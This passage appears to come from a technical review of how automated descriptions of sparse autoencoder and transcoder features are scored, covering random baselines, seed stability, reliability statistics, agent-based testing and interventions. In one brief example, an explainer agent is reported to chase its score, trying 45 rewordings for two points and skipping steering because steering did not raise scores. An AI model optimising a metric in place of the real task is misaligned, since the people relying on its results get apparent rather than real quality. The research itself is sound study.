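McCann expresses the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, anyone who reads it still needs log₂ n bits to tell which is meant. The average over all features is

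unresolved bits = Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n

where the sum runs over the labels. A unique label adds nothing to this sum, while "plural nouns" leaves 6.66 bits unresolved for each of its features. The average is 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

Detection does not penalise collisions, so McCann proposes discrimination scoring. For a feature f, this takes k other features that tend to be active on the same text. For each such feature g, it pairs a passage that activates f but not g with one that activates g but not f. A judge who has only f's description rates how likely f is to activate on each passage:

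discrimination score = share of pairs in which f's passage gets the higher rating

According to the researchers' notes, some "plural nouns" features activate in algebra and others in scientific text. For such a pair, the label "plural nouns" should score about 0.5, and "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. McCann estimates that the test, with eight similar features and four pairs for each, would take about 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet run it, so nobody knows how typical machine-written descriptions would score. Lamsiyah and colleagues place tests against similar features among the stronger kinds of evidence for a description.

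McCann also suggests a less compute-intensive correction, which divides a detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, even if the label were entirely accurate. The correction is also easy to evade, because "plural NPs" (plural noun phrases) counts as a different label.

The figures probably overstate how often a random pair of features would share a label. The 15 most common labels cover 326 of the 722 features, or 45 percent, and all 15 are about things like singular and plural, gender, or whether a noun refers to something living. A sample spread over more topics would probably have fewer repeats. On the other hand, 722 features are a tiny fraction of a modern dictionary. Distinguishing 16 million features takes about 24 bits, and most of these labels have three words or fewer.

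Labels repeated across layers are also less worrying than McCann suggests. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so several dictionaries may each learn a feature for the same property, as with the Copenhagen features in successive transcoder layers. McCann treats features in different layers as necessarily distinct. The Copenhagen features are separate units, but the same label would be correct for all of them, and adding the layer would tell them apart.

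Differences in layer don't explain every shared description, though. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" come from only 18 combinations of layer and model component, so some must come from the same combination. All ten features labelled "she" come from a single layer and component, as do all nine labelled "he". Feature splitting is a likely cause. If so, only narrower descriptions could distinguish which uses of "she" activate each feature.

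## What high scores show, and how stable they are

Description scores measure only how well descriptions predict activations, but researchers often take high scores as evidence that an SAE or transcoder has found properties that the language model learned to represent. One way to check whether the scores reflect learning is to run the same test on an untrained model and see whether they fall.

### Features from random models

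Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, and in a third they used the published weights from before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so two uses of "the" had unrelated vectors.

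The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of every version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Randomised versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised versions was narrower in larger models.

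In layer 20 of one randomised model, a feature activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The model needs no knowledge to produce such a feature, because the token starts from the same embedding each time and fixed random weights tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs.

A short calculation shows how the structure of text can survive random weights. Suppose x = Dz, where z lists which of many sparse properties are present and each column of D is the direction of one property. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

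Wx = (WD)z

The directions change but the list z does not, so an SAE can still recover the properties. Real layers are also nonlinear, but in small experiments, data looked, if anything, sparser after passing through a random MLP. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

One measure did separate trained models from random ones. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each token t in its top examples, and then the entropy of those shares:

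H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that activates only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation evenly among four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay lower in the randomised ones. The control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone does not distinguish the trained model. The control's descriptions predicted almost nothing, whereas some of the trained model's features activated on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, because a feature for words that start with S would also activate on many tokens.

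Anthropic's experiment with shuffled weights had pointed to the same difference between single-token features and other features. Heap and colleagues, however, cite earlier work on chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language may differ because its concepts tend to be rare, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare.

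A high average score is evidence of learning only if a randomised model scores lower on the same test. Even without that difference, a description such as "the token Stark" may be perfectly accurate.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language models intact and randomised parts of the SAE. Their frozen-encoder and frozen-decoder versions kept the encoder or decoder vectors, respectively, at their random starting values throughout training. A soft-frozen version let the decoder vectors change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above. GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE, then used each description to classify 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random passages that did not.

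For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 0.90 with ordinary training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder. The researchers conclude that interpretable features can emerge even when their directions stay near random starting points. But this comparison reveals little about what activates the features, because the encoder was free to learn. The soft-frozen decoder is also less constrained than it sounds. A vector can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

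The frozen encoder is a better test of whether random activation conditions can get high scores. About 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, while ordinary features averaged 0.90, so the description score did separate the two. Still, 30 percent is a lot for encoder vectors that training never adjusted. This is probably because the top examples for almost any direction tend to be alike, which is the explanation Bolukbasi and colleagues gave for BERT.

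The table shows how the same kinds of SAE did on other tests in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In causal editing, researchers try to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
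| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In 30 comparisons across two models and two types of SAE, ordinary SAEs always had significantly higher explained variance than restricted ones. Their probing scores were significantly higher in only 21 of the comparisons, and their editing scores in only 20.

Explained variance is the most sensitive of these measures, but a high value does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some directions were far more common than others, as real features are, four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. If the same happens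 in language models, many rare properties have no feature of their own, and accurate descriptions of the existing features would not show that any are missing. The study did not include transcoders, so their scores may respond differently to these controls.

### Retraining with another seed

If an SAE finds the properties that a model uses, training it again from different random starting weights should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained nine SAEs of about 32,000 features on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the features of each pair of SAEs one to one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

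Two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features, and about 35 percent of the features in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 percent. Wider dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Features that appeared in more runs had higher description scores on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. For example, the description of one feature, about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.865, but the algorithm paired that feature with one in another run that had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Such a description can be accurate for its own SAE, but the features from a single run are not a complete list of what the model represents.

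In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred in the others. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, though the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. Most features recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

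Stable features, which recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, had higher detection scores than unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5 percent. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent and 32.0 percent, respectively. GPT-5 was 88 percent accurate at classifying features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone.

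Unstable features as a group occupy a similar region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Suppose several properties share a three-dimensional space. One SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no feature counts as recurring. The features would also activate under different conditions and need different descriptions.

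Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence does not validate a description either, because a feature can appear in every run and still have the wrong label.

### A few very large activations

Some of the variation between runs comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values that language models produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that these activations caused 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models to lie along a single direction.

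A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction in many ways. If the direction is (1, 0), one feature with that decoder vector and an activation of 1 is enough. Two features with the vectors (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with an activation of 1, also work because their second components cancel. TopK does not penalise large activations, so each run can learn a different combination. A penalty on the sum of the activations favours the single feature, because its sum is 1 and the pair's is 2.

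These combinations dominate rankings of features by importance, measured as the rise in the model's loss when researchers set a feature to zero. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Adding the penalty raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4 percent to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

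Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In one experiment, the language models Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small took turns writing and scoring feature descriptions. With the direction removed, the average AUROC for the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.551 to 0.732 when Qwen wrote the descriptions, and from 0.669 to 0.743 when Mistral did. Scores also rose in GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The experiment used only one training run per condition and compared different sets of features, because removing the direction changes which features rank as important.

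The features that jointly rebuild the dominant direction probably distort most published averages very little, because they make up only about 1 percent of active features and researchers usually sample features at random. The distortion matters more when researchers choose features by importance.

The dominant direction also affects explained variance, the measure that best separated ordinary SAEs from partly random ones. SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing the direction does not make SAEs stable overall, since the share of all features that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

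### Scoring the same features again

Before the correction, swapping the roles of the two language models raised Pythia-1.4B's average score from 0.551 to 0.669. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much such choices matter by changing one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer or the wording of the description. It scored SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

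They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes from one condition to another. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time, and an ICC of 0 means that a feature's score in one condition does not help predict its score in another. The paper treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. An ICC estimated from a sample can be negative, although a true ratio of variances cannot. The table gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

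| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw of examples | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

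Drawing new examples from the same corpus was enough to make every metric unreliable. For detection, the ICC was 0.178 on Pythia and 0.071 on Apertus, and for simulation it was slightly negative on both. Rewording a description had little effect on detection or simulation scores but a large effect on fuzzing scores, which is a concern for researchers who rely on fuzzing alone.

Averages were steadier than the scores of individual features. Across the four corpora, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while its mean simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. Feature rankings changed much more, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4, a corpus of web text, less than expected by chance.

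The study also compared standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Architecture explained at most 11 percent of the variance in scores. It explained that much for detection scores on Apertus, where the choice of corpus explained 50 percent.

### Low reliability and small gaps

The ICC can be low even when the scores contain only small errors, because it also depends on how much the features differ. Suppose repeated scores for a feature have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the variance within features is 0.01. If the features' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. If the features are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.0025 / 0.0125 = 0.2, even though the measurement error is the same. Features from one SAE may be about equally easy to describe, and then small errors are enough to change their ranking substantially.

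When the wording changed but the examples stayed fixed, detection and simulation scores ranked features consistently. With new examples, the ranking mostly disappeared. Much of the apparent difference between features in a single evaluation therefore comes from which examples the researchers happened to draw. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in the quality of the descriptions, because each draw also produced a new description.

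Averaging over several draws would help. If the errors are independent, the average of k draws has a reliability of

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Detection scores would need to be averaged over about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach an ICC of 0.75. Averaging would not be practical for simulation, where the ICC is close to zero.

Disagreement between corpora can also reflect real differences in a feature's behavior, since a feature for Python syntax should behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* argues that this cannot explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4 because both are general web text. That argument is weak, since the Pile also includes code and academic papers. The results for new draws of examples are stronger evidence of unreliability because all the examples came from one corpus.

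Architectures can differ in their scores even when architecture explains little of the variance. The largest gap on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation. In two groups of equal size, a gap of d standard deviations accounts for d² / (d² + 4) of the variance, which is less than 5 percent here. With 250 features in each group, this gap would still be nearly five times its standard error. But the same two architectures differed by only 0.01 standard deviations on fuzzing, so a clear gap on one metric may not appear on another.

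Random errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average over hundreds of features, but a different corpus or explainer can shift the whole average. The skip transcoders' lead of 4 to 12 points over SAEs, measured within one pipeline, is therefore unlikely to be due to random error. A gap of two points is much less reliable. The difference between 0.88 and 0.90 for partly random and ordinary SAEs came from a single run with 200 features each, and changing the corpus alone moved Pythia's mean detection score by about three points. When two papers use different pipelines, even a larger gap between their scores may not reflect any difference between the dictionaries.

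The researchers recommend repeating an evaluation with new draws and reporting the ICC before attributing a gap in scores to architecture. They used one scorer and one layer of each model, so they may have missed other sources of variation. Repeated draws matter most to anyone who uses scores to pick individual features, because errors that cancel in an average can still affect which features rank in the top ten.

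## Testing descriptions with new inputs and interventions

Averaging over more draws makes a description's score more reliable, but it won't reveal a mistake that no passage in the corpus exposes. Some researchers therefore began to test descriptions by experiment. They choose or write inputs on which a wrong description should fail, and revise the description if it fails. They also change the features' activations to see what the features do.

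### Counterexamples from similar text

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address the tendency of automatic descriptions to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They test each description on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. McCann's discrimination scoring instead looks for hard cases among similar features.

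For the "don't stop" feature, one such sentence would be "the bus will stop here", where the description "the word stop" wrongly predicts activation. An explainer model can use failures like this to add the missing negation to the description.

Ma and colleagues write each description as a set of components, which can cover a polysemantic feature's different triggers, and refine it through a tree of revisions. Both changes improved the descriptions. The similar sentences found by search also exposed biases in existing methods, but the search can return only sentences that someone has already written.

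### Agents that write their own test sentences

An explainer that can run the language model can also write its own test sentences. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does this, using a system of language models that works in a loop. The agent starts from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four possible triggers. For each trigger, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, runs it through the model being studied and measures the feature's activation.

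The agent accepts the hypothesis if the activation is strong and rejects it if tests keep failing. After a partial match, it rewords the hypothesis. After a clear contradiction, it can keep the wording and write a different sentence to find out why the first one failed. The final description combines all the accepted hypotheses, so it can cover more than one trigger.

Neuronpedia described one transcoder feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions with "n't". The agent found that "won't" and "don't" gave zero activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". The agent also tested a Gemma 2 2B feature described as responding to multithreading synchronization. The feature activated on locking code in Python, C++ and Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

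Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 to write the descriptions in both cases. Generative accuracy measures how reliably text written from a description activates the feature. Predictive accuracy measures how well the description predicts activations on held-out text. The table shows averages over four layers of each model, with ten features per layer.

| Features | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
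|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, SAE | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, transcoder | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose much more than predictive accuracy. One reason may be that the agent practises writing sentences that activate the feature, which is what generative accuracy measures. A description that is too narrow can also score well. If a feature activated on both "can't" and "cannot", the description "can't" would still get a perfect generative score. Because the first hypotheses come from the top ten passages, the agent may also miss triggers that produce only weak activations.

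*SAEExplainer*, which trains its explainer with activations as feedback, has a similar limit in its generative test. The test prompts a model for sentences that clearly match the description, so it can't reveal triggers the description leaves out.

### Adversarial inputs

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses a wider range of tests. By default it writes 24 test cases, including positive, negative, edge and adversarial ones, and calculates accuracy for each kind as well as overall. A description that is too broad should do well on the positive cases and badly on the negative ones, so the separate figures help diagnose the fault. On Gemma 2 models, the agent improved on descriptions written in a single step.

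*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested candidate reasoning features with adversarial inputs. Besides inserting associated tokens to switch the features on, it used a language model to paraphrase the reasoning passages that activated them most strongly, and some paraphrases suppressed the activation. Another version of the study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. In its simplified mathematical analysis, a sparsity penalty favours stable cues that accompany a behaviour over the more varied activity within it. Words such as "wait" vary much less than the reasoning around them.

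### When to stop testing

An agent that keeps revising until a description passes will sometimes accept a bad one by luck. The agent with 24 test cases has a default target of 80 percent accuracy, so a description needs at least 20 correct answers to pass. A description with a true accuracy of 65 percent has about a 4 percent chance of passing a single round, and about a 35 percent chance of passing at least once in ten rounds of new cases.

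Sequential tests correct for this. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses e-processes, which are running totals that start at 1 and do not grow on average if the hypothesis under test is false. In the example above, a researcher could multiply the total by 0.80/0.65 after each correct answer and by 0.20/0.35 after each wrong one. For a description with a true accuracy of 65 percent, the average multiplier is

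0.65 × (0.80 / 0.65) + 0.35 × (0.20 / 0.35) = 1

The chance that such a total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks it. The researcher can therefore stop testing at any point without raising the risk of a false positive above 5 percent.

Khera applies the method to interventions. For each feature, the test compares the model's behaviour with and without the feature, to establish whether the feature is necessary. Testing thousands of features would still produce many false positives, so Khera also uses a procedure called e-BH. It ranks m features by their totals and accepts the largest group of k features for which

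k-th highest total ≥ m / (k × α)

where α is the tolerated rate of false discoveries. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, accepting 50 features requires each of them to have a total of at least 200. The guarantee holds even if the results for different features depend on one another, which is likely when features overlap. Khera's test concerns what features do, but the same mathematics would work for an agent's test sentences.

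### Why human experts scored below the standard pipeline

More thorough testing doesn't necessarily raise a description's score. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing and scoring features. They judged that 19 of the first 50 descriptions for a Gemma 2 2B SAE failed. Seven had the wrong scope, seven described inputs when the feature was better described by its effect on the output, two were factually wrong and three were unclear. For example, Delphi described a feature for tokens ending in "u" as detecting "short substrings".

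They then built an agent that could sample weak activations, write contrasting sentences and steer the model by adding to a feature's activation during text generation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated descriptions and did the scoring. Human interpretability researchers also described the features, using Neuronpedia to test their own prompts and steer the model. The table gives the average scores, in percent, on the 27 features that all three described.

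| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the quality of SAE features limits the scores. On that view, splitting, absorption and polysemanticity leave many features without a clean description, so better methods can't help much. But feature quality doesn't explain why the experts scored so far below the other two methods on the same features.

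In one of the paper's examples, however, the experts' description probably scored low because the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trouble applying its longer wording. Delphi described the feature as "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 percent on detection, so nearly all the activating test passages must have fit that description. The experts' description covered "so far" as well as "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 percent. Anyone who applied it correctly would mark every passage that Delphi's description matched. The extra phrases could lower the score only if they appeared in the inactive passages, and they are too rare to explain such a large drop.

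The embedding scores fit this explanation. They don't depend on a language model following a complicated description, and the experts were only 1.6 points behind on them. This evidence is limited because embedding scores correlate only weakly with human ratings.

Describing a feature's effect also earns little credit in detection scoring. The experts wrote that another feature anticipates a next token related to applications. Their description scored 55 percent, while Delphi's description of the input patterns scored 85.5 percent.

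The agent adapted its behavior to the score too. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, because the results didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description did better than both Delphi and the agent.

This doesn't prove that the experts' descriptions were better, because Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them by their own criteria, which include covering edge cases and stating effects. One expert description, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, had seemed accurate in manual tests but scored 30.5 percent on detection, well below chance. If a description leads to wrong predictions that often, its wording is at least part of the problem.

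There may also be a limit to how well any description can score for some features. For features where one token accounted for at least half of the activations, the best description of each feature scored 91.6 percent on average. For features where no token accounted for more than a tenth, the average was 76.7 percent. Each group contained only five features, and a scorer that is less accurate with complicated descriptions would produce the same pattern.

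A useful further test would be to generate new sentences from all three descriptions and measure the activations. Han and colleagues found large differences in generative accuracy between methods with similar predictive accuracy, so detection scores may not reflect real improvements. But agents are expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or at least $390,000 for a million features, whereas EleutherAI's pipeline could write a million descriptions for about $200.

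### Descriptions from the feature's own vector

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, avoid the cost of collecting examples for each new feature by training a language model to describe a feature from its decoder vector alone. They insert the decoder vector d into the model's internal vectors at several positions in a fixed prompt:

new vector = h + α × n × d / ‖d‖

Here h is the original vector, n is the average length of the vectors at those positions, and α sets the strength. The layers after the insertion learn to write the feature's description. For each SAE, the researchers trained on 12,000 to 48,000 features with Neuronpedia descriptions, keeping only descriptions that a language model judged specific and well supported. The trained model can then describe unseen features, including those from separately trained SAEs. With a linear map between two models' activation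 spaces, it can also describe features from other models.

Meng and colleagues measured how often a judge found that the new description agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version, for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, agreed on 52.3 percent of a broad sample of unseen features and 80.5 percent of a stricter selection from the start of the dictionary. These early features may be easier to describe because the SAE's Matryoshka training encourages them to be useful on their own. With 12,000 training examples, agreement was 48.1 percent in layer 16 of the 27B model, 24.5 percent in layer 53 of the same model, and 3.9 percent in layer 22 of the 1B model.

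Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia's descriptions doesn't establish that a description is correct, because Neuronpedia's descriptions are inferred from activating text. The model may therefore learn their faults, such as being too broad.

Methods that use only a feature's decoder vector have a more basic limitation, since the encoder determines when the feature activates. They can work if the encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found that the two are closely aligned in SAEs for Gemma 2. But absorption can change the encoder without changing the decoder, as with the "starts with L" feature that stays off on "lion", and these methods cannot detect this exception. They would probably be less reliable for transcoders, because a transcoder's encoder reads an MLP's input while its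 decoder writes the MLP's output.

Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation vector instead of one feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns the vector into text and another turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the resulting texts preserve 60 to 80 percent of the variance. The post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* applies the first model to SAE feature directions. Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a text can contain enough information to identify a vector and still explain it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective doesn't require faithful texts, and they found some that were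 right about the theme but wrong about details, such as which king a passage mentioned. In one causal test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a text about a planned rhyme, then steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructed vectors. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which shows that the direction affects the output but not that every claim in the text is true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B identified attributes such as a writer's native language more accurately from these texts than from the writing itself, for almost every wording of the question. The texts could therefore be a good source of hypotheses about what activates a feature, but those hypotheses would still need testing.

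### Describing a feature by its effect

For some features, the effect is much easier to describe than the trigger. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts share no simple pattern. Its description had a detection score of 0.6. An explainer can describe the effect just from the words the model produces, but to state the triggers exactly, it would have to approximate how the model predicts a word about reputation.

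*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced intervention scoring for features like this. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with a change to the feature. A scorer then reads each continuation and calculates how probable the description is. The score is

S = average of [log p(description | changed text) − log p(description | normal text)]

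If the log probability of "words about reputation" is −18 after the changed text and −25 after the normal text, that pair contributes 7 to the average. A positive score means changing the feature makes the output fit the description better.

A strong enough intervention can force the model to repeat one word, which is easy to describe but reveals little about the feature's ordinary role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities. They found that their intervention score could be used to identify interpretable features that the other scores missed. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the features they examined are better described by their output. Even a perfect intervention score does not show when the feature activates on its own.

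Researchers can also estimate a feature's direct effect without generating text. They multiply its decoder vector by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts internal vectors into a score for each possible next token. Liu and Deng explain that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) used the highest-scoring tokens to improve descriptions written by a language model.

Liu and Deng studied features using only the weights. To estimate which tokens activate a feature, they multiplied its encoder vector by the token embeddings, as Dunefsky and colleagues had done for transcoders. To estimate which tokens it promotes, they multiplied its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

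In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with a clear group of input tokens was high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share with a clear group of output tokens rose from near zero to more than half in the last layer. So in this model, a list of tokens derived from the weights may be a good guide to what triggers a feature in early layers and to a feature's effects in late ones. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, both shares were high at the start and end and lower in the middle.

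The decoder vectors of some features change where attention heads in the next layer attend, a role that neither list of tokens shows. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which features would change what a head attends to, then switched those features off. In the median case, this affected attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as switching off a similar feature without the predicted role, depending on the layer and model. A description such as "activates on the word 'because'" could be entirely accurate and still omit this role.

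The exact shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting features, but the pattern across layers was fairly stable when they moved the cutoffs. Their interventions support the predictions about output tokens and attention, but they point out that switching a feature off doesn't properly test what activates it. Testing that requires changing the input, as WeightLens does.

### Whether activation identifies the features that matter

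Researchers often choose which features to steer or switch off by how closely the features' activations follow a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests whether this method finds the features with the largest effects. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked first by activation hardly changed this probability, but switching off the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the answer. Guo, Li and Chen selected this example after their main analysis, so it does not show how common the problem is.

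Instead of ranking features by activation, Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention from the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes in each direction of activation space:

estimated effect = average of (change to the activation vector · gradient)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and the output rises by 0.05 for each unit along its decoder vector. Switching the feature off should then lower the output by 0.1. In four pairs of models and SAEs, this estimate predicted the correct direction of change in 91 to 97 percent of cases where switching off a feature had an effect. A linear probe, which fits the output to the feature's activity on ordinary prompts, was right in only 17 to 35 percent. This may be partly because the probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier.

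The problem extends beyond this probe, because running a model on ordinary text can only show how its output changes along directions in which its activations vary. Suppose two models compute x and x + 5y, and y is zero on every prompt. Their outputs are identical on those prompts, but intervening to raise y by 1 leaves the first output unchanged and raises the second by 5. Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the model, no score based only on observed activations and outputs can determine the effect of such an intervention.

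This problem was severe in the experiments because each group had at most 11 prompts, which can vary along at most ten independent directions. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those directions. A larger sample would cover more directions, but computing the gradient is simpler and takes only one backward pass through the model per prompt. Features selected by their estimated effects also had larger average effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation.

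The 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL had more success with rankings based on activations, but it replaced the activations of large groups of neurons with those from other real prompts, which probably stayed closer to the model's normal range. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by contrast, steering the candidate reasoning features in a small experiment hardly changed the model's benchmark results.

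A feature's activation condition determines where the feature can have an effect. If the feature is inactive on every token of a passage, it adds nothing to the output of the SAE or transcoder, so switching it off changes nothing. But the condition doesn't determine the direction or size of the effect where the feature is active. Two features could activate on the same tokens but have opposite decoder vectors, so that one promotes "Turkish" and the other suppresses it.

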